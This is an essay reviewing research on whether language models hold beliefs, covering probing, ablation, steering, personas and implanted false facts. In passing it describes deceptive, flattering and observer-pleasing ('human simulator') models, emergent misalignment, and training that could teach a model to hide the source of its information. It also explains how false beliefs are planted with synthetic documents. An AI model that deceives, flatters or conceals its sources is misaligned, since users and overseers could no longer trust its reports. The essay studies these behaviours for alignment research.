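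Yetman considers Herrmann and Levinstein's standard too loose and would tighten it with the conditions on robust behaviour and causal role. These conditions make "rely on" more precise, but they don't capture "in a role appropriate for belief", because edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex could meet both without encoding beliefs.

### The same belief in an honest model and a deceptive one

Some representations have an obvious use. After the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the state for "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become the more probable word. Herrmann and Levinstein use this example to show why the use of a belief is harder to test. A belief has no fixed effect on behaviour, because what a person does also depends on what she wants. A woman who believes that the pharmacy is open will go there if she wants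 aspirin, but will stay away if she wants to paint its door while it is shut.

The corresponding problem for models is that an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with more true beliefs, although their outputs differ. Herrmann and Levinstein use the term "master algorithm" for the procedure that combines a model's beliefs with everything else, and say nobody has a good overall understanding of one. The invented figures below are for three models that answer yes-or-no questions, each with a state that correctly marks the true answer. A researcher either reverses this state or blanks it, and blanking forces a model that relies on the state to guess.

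| Model | Truthful answers, state unaltered | State reversed | State blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always deceives | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Agrees with the user, who is right half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two models rely on the state equally, but the experiment changes their answers in opposite directions. The deceiver would badly confuse a researcher who expected truthful answers to become rarer. The experiment has no effect on the flatterer, but the flatterer may still rely on the state for something else, such as setting how firmly it agrees.

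Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at success instead of truthfulness, since a model that moves from false beliefs to true ones should generally get better at its tasks, whatever they are. This works for the deceiver if the researcher knows that deceiving is its task. Even then, correcting a model's beliefs may not improve its performance. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so correcting the rest of the map would not improve his driving, even though he relies on the map throughout.

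### Taking the information away

Harding's test for use, the ablate intervention, reduces the information that an activation carries about a property and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding measures the information in one activation by how certain a probe is when it reads it. Write H for the entropy of a probe's output, g for a probe, h(s) for the activation and a for the change to it. The ablate condition requires that

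H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. If a probe gives "true" a probability of 0.9, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it gives 0.5 after the change, the entropy is 1 bit, and the activation no longer tells the probe anything. The intervention must also meet the control condition, which keeps probes for other properties where they were. Under Harding's definition, the model uses the information on a given input if and only if such an intervention makes the output worse, by the measure of success that belongs to the task.

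Her example shows why the control condition matters. Given "The man with the children [blank] at us", BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT relies on information about which nouns are singular, so she erases that information, and the two verbs become about equally probable. But if her change also damaged BERT's information about the sentence's syntax, BERT might no longer identify "man" as the verb's subject, which would produce the same result.

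Researchers were already removing information from activations in this spirit before Harding wrote. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called their version amnesic probing in a 2021 paper of that name. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then she checks whether the model still performs its task. To delete a direction w of length 1 from an activation h, she computes

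h − (h·w)w

The earlier example used the two-number activations (2.0, 1.5) for "Paris is in France" and (0.5, −0.5) for "Paris is in Japan", with a probe that adds the two numbers. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (0.5, −0.5). Both pairs now add up to zero, so the old probe can't separate the sentences. A new probe that subtracts the second number from the first still can, because it gets 0.5 for France and 1.0 for Japan. This is why the method needs several rounds, and why Jayabahu could still read the secret value with a fresh probe after deleting one direction from a deceptive model.

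Each round of repeated deletion also removes whatever else the model stores along the deleted direction, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the control condition holds. It removes only what a linear probe can find, but the later layers are nonlinear and could use information that such a probe misses.

It is easy to leave out the check on the model's performance. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho and colleagues deleted the direction that marked correct answers in five models. Probes then fell to chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, and Cho and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary. The result shows that linear probes need the direction to detect correct answers. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction, because the probes would fall to chance even if the model had never relied on it.

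### Swapping and pushing

Instead of blanking a state, a researcher can replace the part of one sentence's activation that marks truth with the corresponding part from another sentence. Cho and colleagues did this on the same five models with distributed alignment search, which learns which few dimensions to swap between a correct answer and an incorrect one to reverse the prediction of which is correct. They tried swapping from 1 to 32 dimensions, and the method worked best with one to five. This limits how much of the activation carries the effect. But they report the result as an AUROC for correctness, which doesn't show how many of the model's own answers a swap would change.

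Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark made an early attempt to use it to show that a truth direction affects the model's output. Their direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe the design, the model receives a prompt such as "Determine whether the following statement is true or false: Paris is in France", and the researchers record the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. They then change the activations so that a state marking truth marks falsity instead, or the reverse, and record the probabilities again. If the model gets systematically worse, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as evidence that it was using those states to encode truth.

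It is evidence, but a push can change the output even if the model normally ignores the direction of the push. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, x and y. For true sentences x is 2, and for false ones it is −2, so a probe can read truth perfectly from x. The number y records whether the wording is familiar (1) or not (−1). Suppose that the later layers compute

score = y + max(0, x − 5)

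and that the model answers "True" when the score is positive. On ordinary sentences x never reaches 5, so the second term is always zero and the model judges by familiarity alone.

| Sentence | Activation (x, y) | Score | Score with x blanked to 0 | Score after adding 10 to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| True, unfamiliar | (2, −1) | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| False, familiar | (−2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
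| False, unfamiliar | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Adding 10 to x makes the model answer "True" to everything, but this alone doesn't show that the model normally uses x. Blanking x changes nothing, and neither does swapping the x of a true sentence with that of a false one. The later layers can respond to x, but they don't on ordinary sentences.

The usual control for steering is a random push, which would not expose the mistake. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random push of length 10 typically changes each one by about 0.16, so it would leave x far below 5. The control shows that the effect is specific to the chosen direction, but to show that the model relies on that direction, a researcher has to keep her changes within the range that ordinary sentences produce, or remove the information and see what is lost.

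### Nine points on TruthfulQA

Steering has shifted models modestly in the expected direction. Cho and colleagues added the direction of their TruthfulQA probe to the activations at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 held-out questions. Without steering, 56 per cent of its answers were wrong. The strongest push away from correctness raised this to 61 per cent and the strongest push towards it lowered it to 52, a total swing of 9.1 percentage points. Adding a random direction instead changed the error rate by −0.8 points, and adding a direction at right angles to the probe's changed it by −0.3. Their abstract gives 9.1 points as the effect on six models, but that figure is for Qwen2-7B alone. Across all six, the swings ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

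The error rate fell steadily as the push went from one extreme to the other. That counts against a dormant pathway like the one in the invented example, where only a large push in one direction has any effect. The later layers of these models probably respond to the direction in ordinary conditions. Cho and colleagues claim only that one direction at one layer contributes to the output.

It is less clear how much the model's answers depend on the direction the probe found. The probe separated correct from incorrect answers very well in Qwen2-7B, with an AUROC of 0.94, yet even the strongest push towards correctness left the model wrong on more than half of the questions. A stronger push might have done more, or the model's answers may depend mostly on other things. The experiment also doesn't establish that the direction marks truth. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA tend to be popular ones, so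 pushing the model away from popular answers would lower the error rate too.

### The best direction for reading is not the best for changing

The direction a probe learns is also a questionable choice for testing whether the model uses the information. Suppose x is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, plus random noise unrelated to truth, and y is that same noise. The best probe computes x − y, which cancels the noise exactly, but true and false sentences differ on average only in x. If the later layers use x and ignore y, a push of length 1 along x changes what they use by 1. A push of the same length in the probe's direction, (1, −1), changes x by only about 0.71, because it also changes y. Steering with the probe therefore understates the effect of the model's truth information, even though the model relies on that information and the probe decodes it perfectly.

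Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in real models. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion weights, one each from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, and two properties: whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, and whether a Yelp review is positive. For each model and property, they built a series of directions, ranging from one that corrects heavily for variation unrelated to the property to the plain difference between the two averages, the kind of direction that Marks and Tegmark used. A stronger push has larger effects of every kind, so they compared directions at the strength where each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

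The best directions for reading ranked examples with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, while the plain difference between averages reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering, however, lay closer to the plain difference in all six combinations. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for a true answer over a false one by only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the plain difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the property.

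These results weaken common arguments that infer from steering strength whether a model uses the information a probe finds. If the probe's direction steers weakly, the model may still rely on the information and store it along a neighbouring direction. A direction that changes answers strongly can also be poor at telling true from false, with an AUROC as low as 0.60, so pushing along it must change other things besides the model's record of truth.

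Sadeghi and Becker then tested whether steering could make a model admit ignorance. Using 4,000 questions about little-known facts, they estimated a direction that separated questions the model never got right in six attempts from those it got right at least once. When steered towards "unknown", the models said they didn't know more often, mainly on questions where their wrong answers had changed between attempts. Abstentions on these questions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 5, 4 and 2 points on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

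This may not show that the models have a state of uncertainty and act on it. A random push also produced more abstentions on the unstable questions than on the stable ones, though far fewer than the chosen push, so part of the pattern arises because unstable answers change under any disturbance. The labels are a bigger problem, because between 68 and 92 per cent of the questions that a model never got right were ones it had declined to answer. The "unknown" direction may therefore mark the intention to decline. If so, pushing along it produces refusals for much the same reason that adding the vector for a word produces the word.

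Steering did little to bring out correct answers. On questions where the model's main answer was wrong but one of five further attempts was right, steering made 11, 3 and 3 per cent of answers correct in the three models, while a random push made 6, 6 and 9 per cent correct. These figures come from 33 to 71 questions per model. Sadeghi and Becker think both pushes just tipped answers that were nearly tied.

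### A signal that steering could not correct

The most thorough negative result comes from Liu (2026), *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu had a LLaMA model with eight billion weights reason through each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, and labelled a wrong attempt "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten. A linear probe separated overthinking from other failures with 71.6 per cent accuracy. Always guessing the more common kind of failure would have scored 66.7 per cent, so the signal was real but weak.

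Liu then tried to correct the failures by steering the model on 1,273 new questions, using 29 set-ups that varied the direction, layers and strength. No set-up reliably improved accuracy. Steering each kind of failure with its own vector changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering every answer along the direction shared by the kinds of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The steering was strong enough to change between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely. The answers also became lopsided, with one option making up between a third and a half of them.

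If steering worked by repairing the state that the probe reads, it should have helped most on the questions where the probe was most confident. Liu found a correlation of only −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering. Weak probes produce weak correlations, so a low value is partly to be expected, but one this close to zero gives no support to the idea that the steering vector acted on what the probe was reading.

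Deleting the direction gave a different result from pushing along it. When Liu deleted the overthinking direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 177 answers damaged and 131 corrected, while deleting random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. By the logic of amnesic probing, the model was using something along that direction. But about 88 per cent of the overthinking direction coincided with the direction shared by all kinds of failure, so the deletion falls well short of Harding's control condition. Liu accepts that the damage has two possible explanations. Correct reasoning may need the direction, or a record of failure may overlap with computations that matter for other reasons. A deletion that partly corrected for the overlap did less damage (2.1 points), but the difference was within the range of chance.

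Timing may also explain the failure to correct anything. Liu's probe read the last token of the finished answer. A language model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a state at the end of the answer cannot have caused an earlier mistake. A probe that read the end of the question, before any reasoning, was only 54.4 per cent accurate, where guessing would score 50. The signal seems to build up while the model is going wrong, so it seems more like a symptom than a cause. It can still be useful. A related probe, trained to recognise correct answers, helped to decide which answers to withhold, and keeping only the 60 per cent it rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

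This evidence concerns whether a model has overthought, and Liu says the label describes a pattern of behaviour, not a mechanism. It bears on belief only indirectly, by showing that a signal can be decodable without providing a way to control the model's behaviour.

### When a push does nothing

Jayabahu's game shows most clearly why we shouldn't infer too much from a failure to steer. Steering had almost no effect, even though the model must have been using the secret value. The later layers may have read the value from a different direction, an earlier layer or another copy.

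As further possible explanations, Liu cites studies finding that models counteract a steering vector after it is added, and others finding that steering stops working once a model has committed to a line of reasoning. Steering can also fail because a linear change is too crude. When Liu replaced the fixed vector with a small neural network that learned to alter each activation, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The network corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The gain was modest, but no fixed vector had produced a reliable one.

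A failed push therefore shows that adding this vector, at this layer and strength, does not produce the expected change. It is evidence that the model does not use the information only if the same method works on a property the model is known to use, as Liu's did for refusing requests, the push changes the output of plausible probes, and removing the information leaves the model's performance intact. If a model kept answering correctly after every trace of the supposed truth state had been removed, it would be hard to argue that it had relied on that state.

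### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Marks and Tegmark's prompt asks the model to say whether a statement is true. This is a sensible first test, since asking is also the easiest way to find out what people believe, and answering questions is much of what a chatbot does. But a state that affects only whether the model answers "True" or "False" would pass, and the model might form that state because it was asked for a verdict. Poulis and colleagues' results with the added question "Is the following correct?" suggest that asking can change the state under study.

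Yetman makes a related objection to Harding's criteria, which determine whether a model represents something relative to only one task. A person's map of Toronto should help to explain how she gets between any two parts of the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, if a model believes that the pharmacy is open, that belief should affect how it plans an errand as well as how it answers a quiz.

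Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations are closer to this. In one, a person going out in the rain wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it gives at least some protection, the state passes the test. In the other, a buyer who wants to save money is choosing between record players at $50 and $75. After a push on the state for "75 is bigger than 50", the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper". Both new answers are mistakes that someone with the false belief would make. Recommending the apple would have been much weaker evidence.

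These are thought experiments, and the umbrella case would be hard to test in practice because the sentence about umbrellas appears nowhere in the prompt. A researcher can find the state that the sentence produces when the model reads it, but the same state may not occur while the model is working out what to take. If she pushes the activations along a general truth direction, she may change which claims in the prompt the model treats as true, including the claim that it is raining.

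She could avoid this by putting the claim in the prompt and altering only the activations for that sentence. For example, the user might mention that the pharmacy is open and then ask for advice. She would also vary what the user wants, to separate the belief from a tendency to recommend going.

| What the user wants | Advice if the state marks "The pharmacy is open" as true | Advice if it marks it as false |
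|---|---|---|
| To buy aspirin | Go now | Try another pharmacy |
| To paint the door while the shop is shut | Wait | Go now |

A push that changed what the model took to be true should reverse the advice in both rows, in opposite directions, whereas one that only made the word "go" less likely would have the same effect in both. The deceptive model from the earlier table could be tested in the same way, by telling it whom to mislead.

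The model's inferences need a similar check. If the prompt adds that the pharmacy opens only when the chemist is in, a push towards "open" should also make the model more likely to conclude that the chemist is in. A push on an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the colour of the door, should have neither effect.

A probe's success at reading a state gives little assurance that the model relies on that state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in agents built to call software tools, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 and the model still failed to act. A person who behaved like that might have forgotten the information, had some other aim or never believed it, and a probe's score can't distinguish between these explanations.

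## Has any model been shown to meet all four standards, and would that be enough?

Most researchers have tested one or two of the standards at a time, on different models and with different probes. But a single state has to meet all four to count as a belief-like representation. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, set out to test accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together.

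### Four standards at once

They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the full list of numbers that passes from each layer to the next, and on the outputs of single attention heads. Each layer has many attention heads working side by side, and each head moves its own selection of information from earlier tokens. A head's output is a much shorter list than the residual stream, so a finding about one head locates the information in the model more precisely.

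In their abstract, Mendozza and Søgaard report their results without numbers. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which meets the accuracy standard. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which they count as use. Coherence was moderate, and training the probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists think that a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Minimal functionalism requires only, roughly, that the state responds to how things are and combines with the system's aims to guide what it does.

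They describe coherence as their weakest result, and their way of measuring it may not fully capture the standard. They used calibrated probes and tested probes across datasets. A probe is calibrated if, among the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration makes it reasonable to read a probe's outputs as credences, but it doesn't make them coherent. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to ten sentences, seven of them true, and 0.3 to ten others, three of them true. It gives 0.5 to the negations of all twenty, ten of which are true. The probe is perfectly calibrated, yet its outputs for a sentence and its negation always add up to 1.2 or 0.8. Testing a probe on a new dataset shows whether the same code works there, which is closer to uniformity than to coherence.

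The evidence for use is a bigger problem because the functionalist conclusion depends on it, and reliable steering alone doesn't show that a state plays the role of a belief.

The same attention head would also have to pass every test. If accuracy came from one head and the effects of steering from another, neither would be a belief-like representation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found that even when a model needs a head for its task, a probe can decode information from the head, and restoring it repairs the output on the same prompt, the head's output may not do the same job in a different prompt.

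Mendozza and Søgaard claim only that if an account like minimal functionalism is right, language models can have attitudes such as belief. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their standards as matters of degree, so moderate coherence doesn't disqualify a state from counting as belief-like. Together, the results are reasonable evidence that some models have states that are belief-like to some degree, but they don't yet show that any state plays the role that functionalists assign to belief.

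### What an expert would say

A state might pass all four tests perfectly without being a belief in the tested sentences. For example, it might mark whether a well-informed person would judge a sentence true. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer, call a system that answers on this basis a human simulator.

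Such a state would do well on all four standards. It would look accurate to the researcher, because informed people would agree with her labels. It would be coherent if the simulated person had consistent opinions, and uniform if that person had opinions on every subject. The model might also use it constantly, because tuning rewards answers that people approve of.

The usual example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, but the system has other evidence of the theft, such as a record of the door opening. A probe for the claim "the diamond is in the vault" should output "false" if the system's state represents whether the diamond is there, and "true" if it represents what a guard watching the camera would say.

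A researcher can stage such a theft to rule out a state that simulates the guard, but this won't rule out one that simulates the researcher, who knows about the theft because she staged it. That state would match every label she could give and differ from the truth only where she was mistaken, so neither better staging nor any other test of accuracy would rule it out.

Changing the state is more informative. Suppose the diamond is safely in the vault, and a researcher changes the state from "true" to "false" without changing the rest of the system's information. "The observer" means whichever person the state may simulate.

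| What the system has to do | After the push, if the state marks whether the diamond is there | After the push, if it marks what the observer would say |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report that the observer will accept | Reports that the diamond is safe | Reports that the diamond is missing |
| Recover the diamond if it is missing | Starts a search | Does nothing |

The search matters more than the report. A system that works out the observer's opinion partly from the facts might change its report in either case, but it has no reason to search for a diamond it takes to be in the vault. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the search is a task whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as writing a program that has to run correctly.

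This suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, as written, exclude the human simulator, because they require the model to use the state in a role appropriate for belief. The usual steering experiments don't test for that role. A system that aims only at the observer's approval is a harder case. It would start a search whenever the observer would want one, so the same state would govern both tasks. The system is probably best described as having beliefs about the observer's opinions, which the researcher has mistaken for beliefs about diamonds.

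Models keep track of what others believe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave a model short stories, each paired with a statement of a belief. Simple linear methods applied to the outputs of certain attention heads could decode whether the belief was correct from the point of view of the story's main character and from that of an all-knowing observer. Zhu and colleagues found more heads that represented the observer's view than the character's, and some that represented both. A single head that represents the character's view will look like a truth detector in any story where the character is right.

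### What a character believes

A model may also be playing a character itself. A chatbot normally speaks as a helpful and well-informed assistant. A state that marked what this character takes to be true would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it whenever it wrote the character's lines. The obvious way to separate this state from the model's own beliefs, if it has any, is to change the character. The model's own beliefs should stay the same, just as an actor who plays Aristotle says on stage that the Sun orbits the Earth but still believes the opposite.

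Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran this test on two models, mainly a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of some past era. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether", and 120 false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. A probe that tracks truth should therefore give the two sets similar scores, while one that tracks the persona's opinions should separate them. They trained the truth probes on simple factual statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

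When given a prompt that described the character, the model stated the character's name, birthplace and era every time, but the probe's classifications changed very little. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character moved the probe's scores for false statements the persona would have believed only 0.05 towards "true". All the methods favoured these falsehoods over the ones the persona would have rejected, but the shift was much too small for the probe to classify them as true.

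Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell the two kinds of false statement apart. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, which suggests that the truth probe wasn't detecting what the persona would say. But the comparison is limited because both kinds of statement were false, so the second probe wasn't trained on the persona's opinion of true statements. A better comparison would be a probe trained to separate everything the persona would accept, true or false, from everything it would reject.

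Their second kind of test was behavioural. They had the model assert one of the falsehoods, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehood. The table compares three kinds of training on the Llama model. Open Character Training first trains the model to answer according to a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in general.

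| Training | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different falsehoods from the first two. Its shift was measured on statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, and its other figures cover 13 categories of statement. Even so, the contrast with the persona model is large. The persona model often withdrew a claim while staying in character, as an actor might if asked a serious question.

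If the probed state simply followed the current character, the result would have been very different, so the role-play counterexample doesn't apply to these probes when the character comes from a prompt or light fine-tuning. Results after heavier training are harder to interpret, because the model may have acquired the character's beliefs, or the character may have replaced the default assistant so thoroughly that the probe now tracks the new character. Sturgeon and colleagues cite the view that a model is always selecting some persona that suits its context, and on that view even the original truth direction might belong to the assistant character. But if nothing the model does ever departs from the assistant's opinions, it isn't clear what would make them only the assistant's and not also the model's.

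A refusal to back down does not always indicate a belief either. The model trained into emergent misalignment defended its falsehoods 56 per cent of the time but ordinary truths only 35 per cent of the time. When the persona model was challenged on truths that its persona would have accepted, it defended them 65 per cent of the time. Someone who hears that many experts disagree with her might reasonably back down, and a model tuned to be agreeable might do so whatever it believed. The challenge therefore measures deference as well as belief, and the defence rate for a falsehood means little without the rate for comparable truths.

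### Stability

Character changes also raise the question of how long a state has to last. We expect a woman who learned yesterday that the pharmacy shuts at six to still believe it this morning. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, and it isn't obvious what stability would mean for a model. A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations has the same dispositions next week as today.

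A probe might output "true" for "The pharmacy shuts at six" at the start of a conversation and "false" after several paragraphs about football. The definition of belief as what a probe *would* output if the model read the sentence doesn't specify which of these contexts counts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* found that truth directions are sensitive to context.

Some sensitivity to context is desirable. If a user mentions that the pharmacy has changed its hours, a model that kept marking the sentence giving the old hours as true would be ignoring evidence. The standard should require a state to change when the context contains evidence about the sentence and to stay the same otherwise. A request to play Aristotle isn't evidence about the Sun, and neither is a paragraph about football. A researcher could test this by putting the same sentence after supporting evidence, contrary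 evidence and irrelevant text.

Stability in this sense belongs on the list because a state could meet the other four standards in one prompt format and disappear in every other. It also matters for planning. A model planning an errand may need the pharmacy's hours at several points. Later tokens can read earlier activations through attention, so one state could serve throughout. But if the model worked out the hours again each time and got different answers, different parts of its plan would depend on different "beliefs", and no single belief would explain the plan.

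A stable truth probe doesn't show that the model keeps the same view from one context to the next. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained truth probes on the activations of 16 models, then changed the labels of statements that are neither true nor false and measured how far each probe's dividing line moved. The further the line moves, the more the probe depends on the researcher's definition of truth.

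### Implanting a false belief

Accuracy tests can't identify a false belief without some independent reason to think that the model has it. One way to get such a reason is to implant the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts and asked how deeply the model came to believe them. They define depth by whether an implanted fact affects reasoning about related matters, withstands scrutiny and challenge, and is represented internally like facts the model learned in ordinary training.

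Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, another model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with two simpler methods, stating the fact in a persuasive prompt and editing the few weights that seemed to store the original fact.

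The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training text ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted specific reports in that text or were plausible technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most absurd contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law.

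One implanted fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether this false fact generalised, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models that had learned false facts from documents and models given them only in a prompt used them in such tasks, though less so for the most absurd ones, while weight editing mostly failed to produce this generalisation.

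The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Letting another document-trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. The absurd facts were again the exception. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

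Slocum and colleagues trained linear truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For all but the most absurd facts, the probes tended to classify the new claim as true and the original one as false, in both document-trained and prompted models. So a model could pass a truth probe on a prompted fact and still abandon that fact when challenged in an argument.

This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that prompting barely changed the truth probe's output. But Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to play someone with false beliefs, whereas Slocum and colleagues tried to convince the model that a falsehood was true. Unlike an assigned role, testimony is evidence, so a belief should respond differently to the two.

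Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task harder. They implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and looked for any single direction that separated the true from the false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. Linear probes could not distinguish the model's representations of these claims from its representations of genuine knowledge.

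A difference that a probe can find doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe partly detected how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the style of the training material.

Implanting facts with documents also leaves the old ambiguity between truth and popularity. After 40,000 documents, the claim about cakes is widely asserted in the model's training text, so a state that marks popularity should change along with one that marks truth. The maintenance budget is better evidence here than the probe, because the model has to use the temperature as a premise to get a different estimate, and a record that a sentence is common wouldn't be enough. The model may still have been predicting what a writer who believed the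 claim would say, which the instruction to answer from first principles was meant to prevent.

### Believing whatever the prompt says

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, always with the relevant fact in the prompt, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

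For simple questions, the original model met this test 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. Like document-trained models, the trained model invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated, but it gave up the false fact more readily when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely for false facts as for true ones.

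These facts show why depth and stability need separate tests. If someone wrote the opposite fact between the markers, the model would assert it with the same confidence. Within one conversation, the model might generalise from the fact and represent it much as it does a truth, but across conversations it has no settled view of the matter. Changing its answer in this way would be reasonable if the model treated the markers as a trustworthy source, as a person might rely on a timetable. But people who rely on a timetable can usually say so, and Sutradhar and Roger trained the model not to say that it relies on the markers.

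In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact and never naming the prompt as its source. The measured belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of models trained separately on each fact. They warn that this makes the results harder to trust, because the reward closely resembles the measure and a model could earn the reward by learning to hide where its information came from. The Jacobian lens gives some independent reassurance, since they didn't train against it, but it would miss disbelief that the model represents without using words for falsity.

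Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal directions to categories such as belief is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour. The work on implanted facts partly supports this, because the prompted facts that passed an ordinary truth probe failed under questioning. But it also shows that behaviour is fragile evidence once a developer trains a model to pass the behavioural tests.

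## Can there be belief without a decodable inner state?

If a woman says the pharmacy shuts at six and puts on her coat at half past five, we can tell that she believes it without looking inside her head. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people successfully explained each other's actions by beliefs and desires long before they had much access to what happens in the brain. They accept that on many accounts of belief, a believer needs no inner representation of truth. If one of these accounts is right, failing to find a truth direction in a model doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs.

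### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that attributing those beliefs explains and predicts well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a more exact version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

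Starting from the principle of charity, Donald Davidson's interpreter must work out from a speaker's behaviour alone both what she means and what she believes. Daniel Dennett was more concerned with prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a thing when we ask what it ought to believe, given its purposes and the information it has had, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs. On his view, if the predictions are good enough, it has the beliefs.

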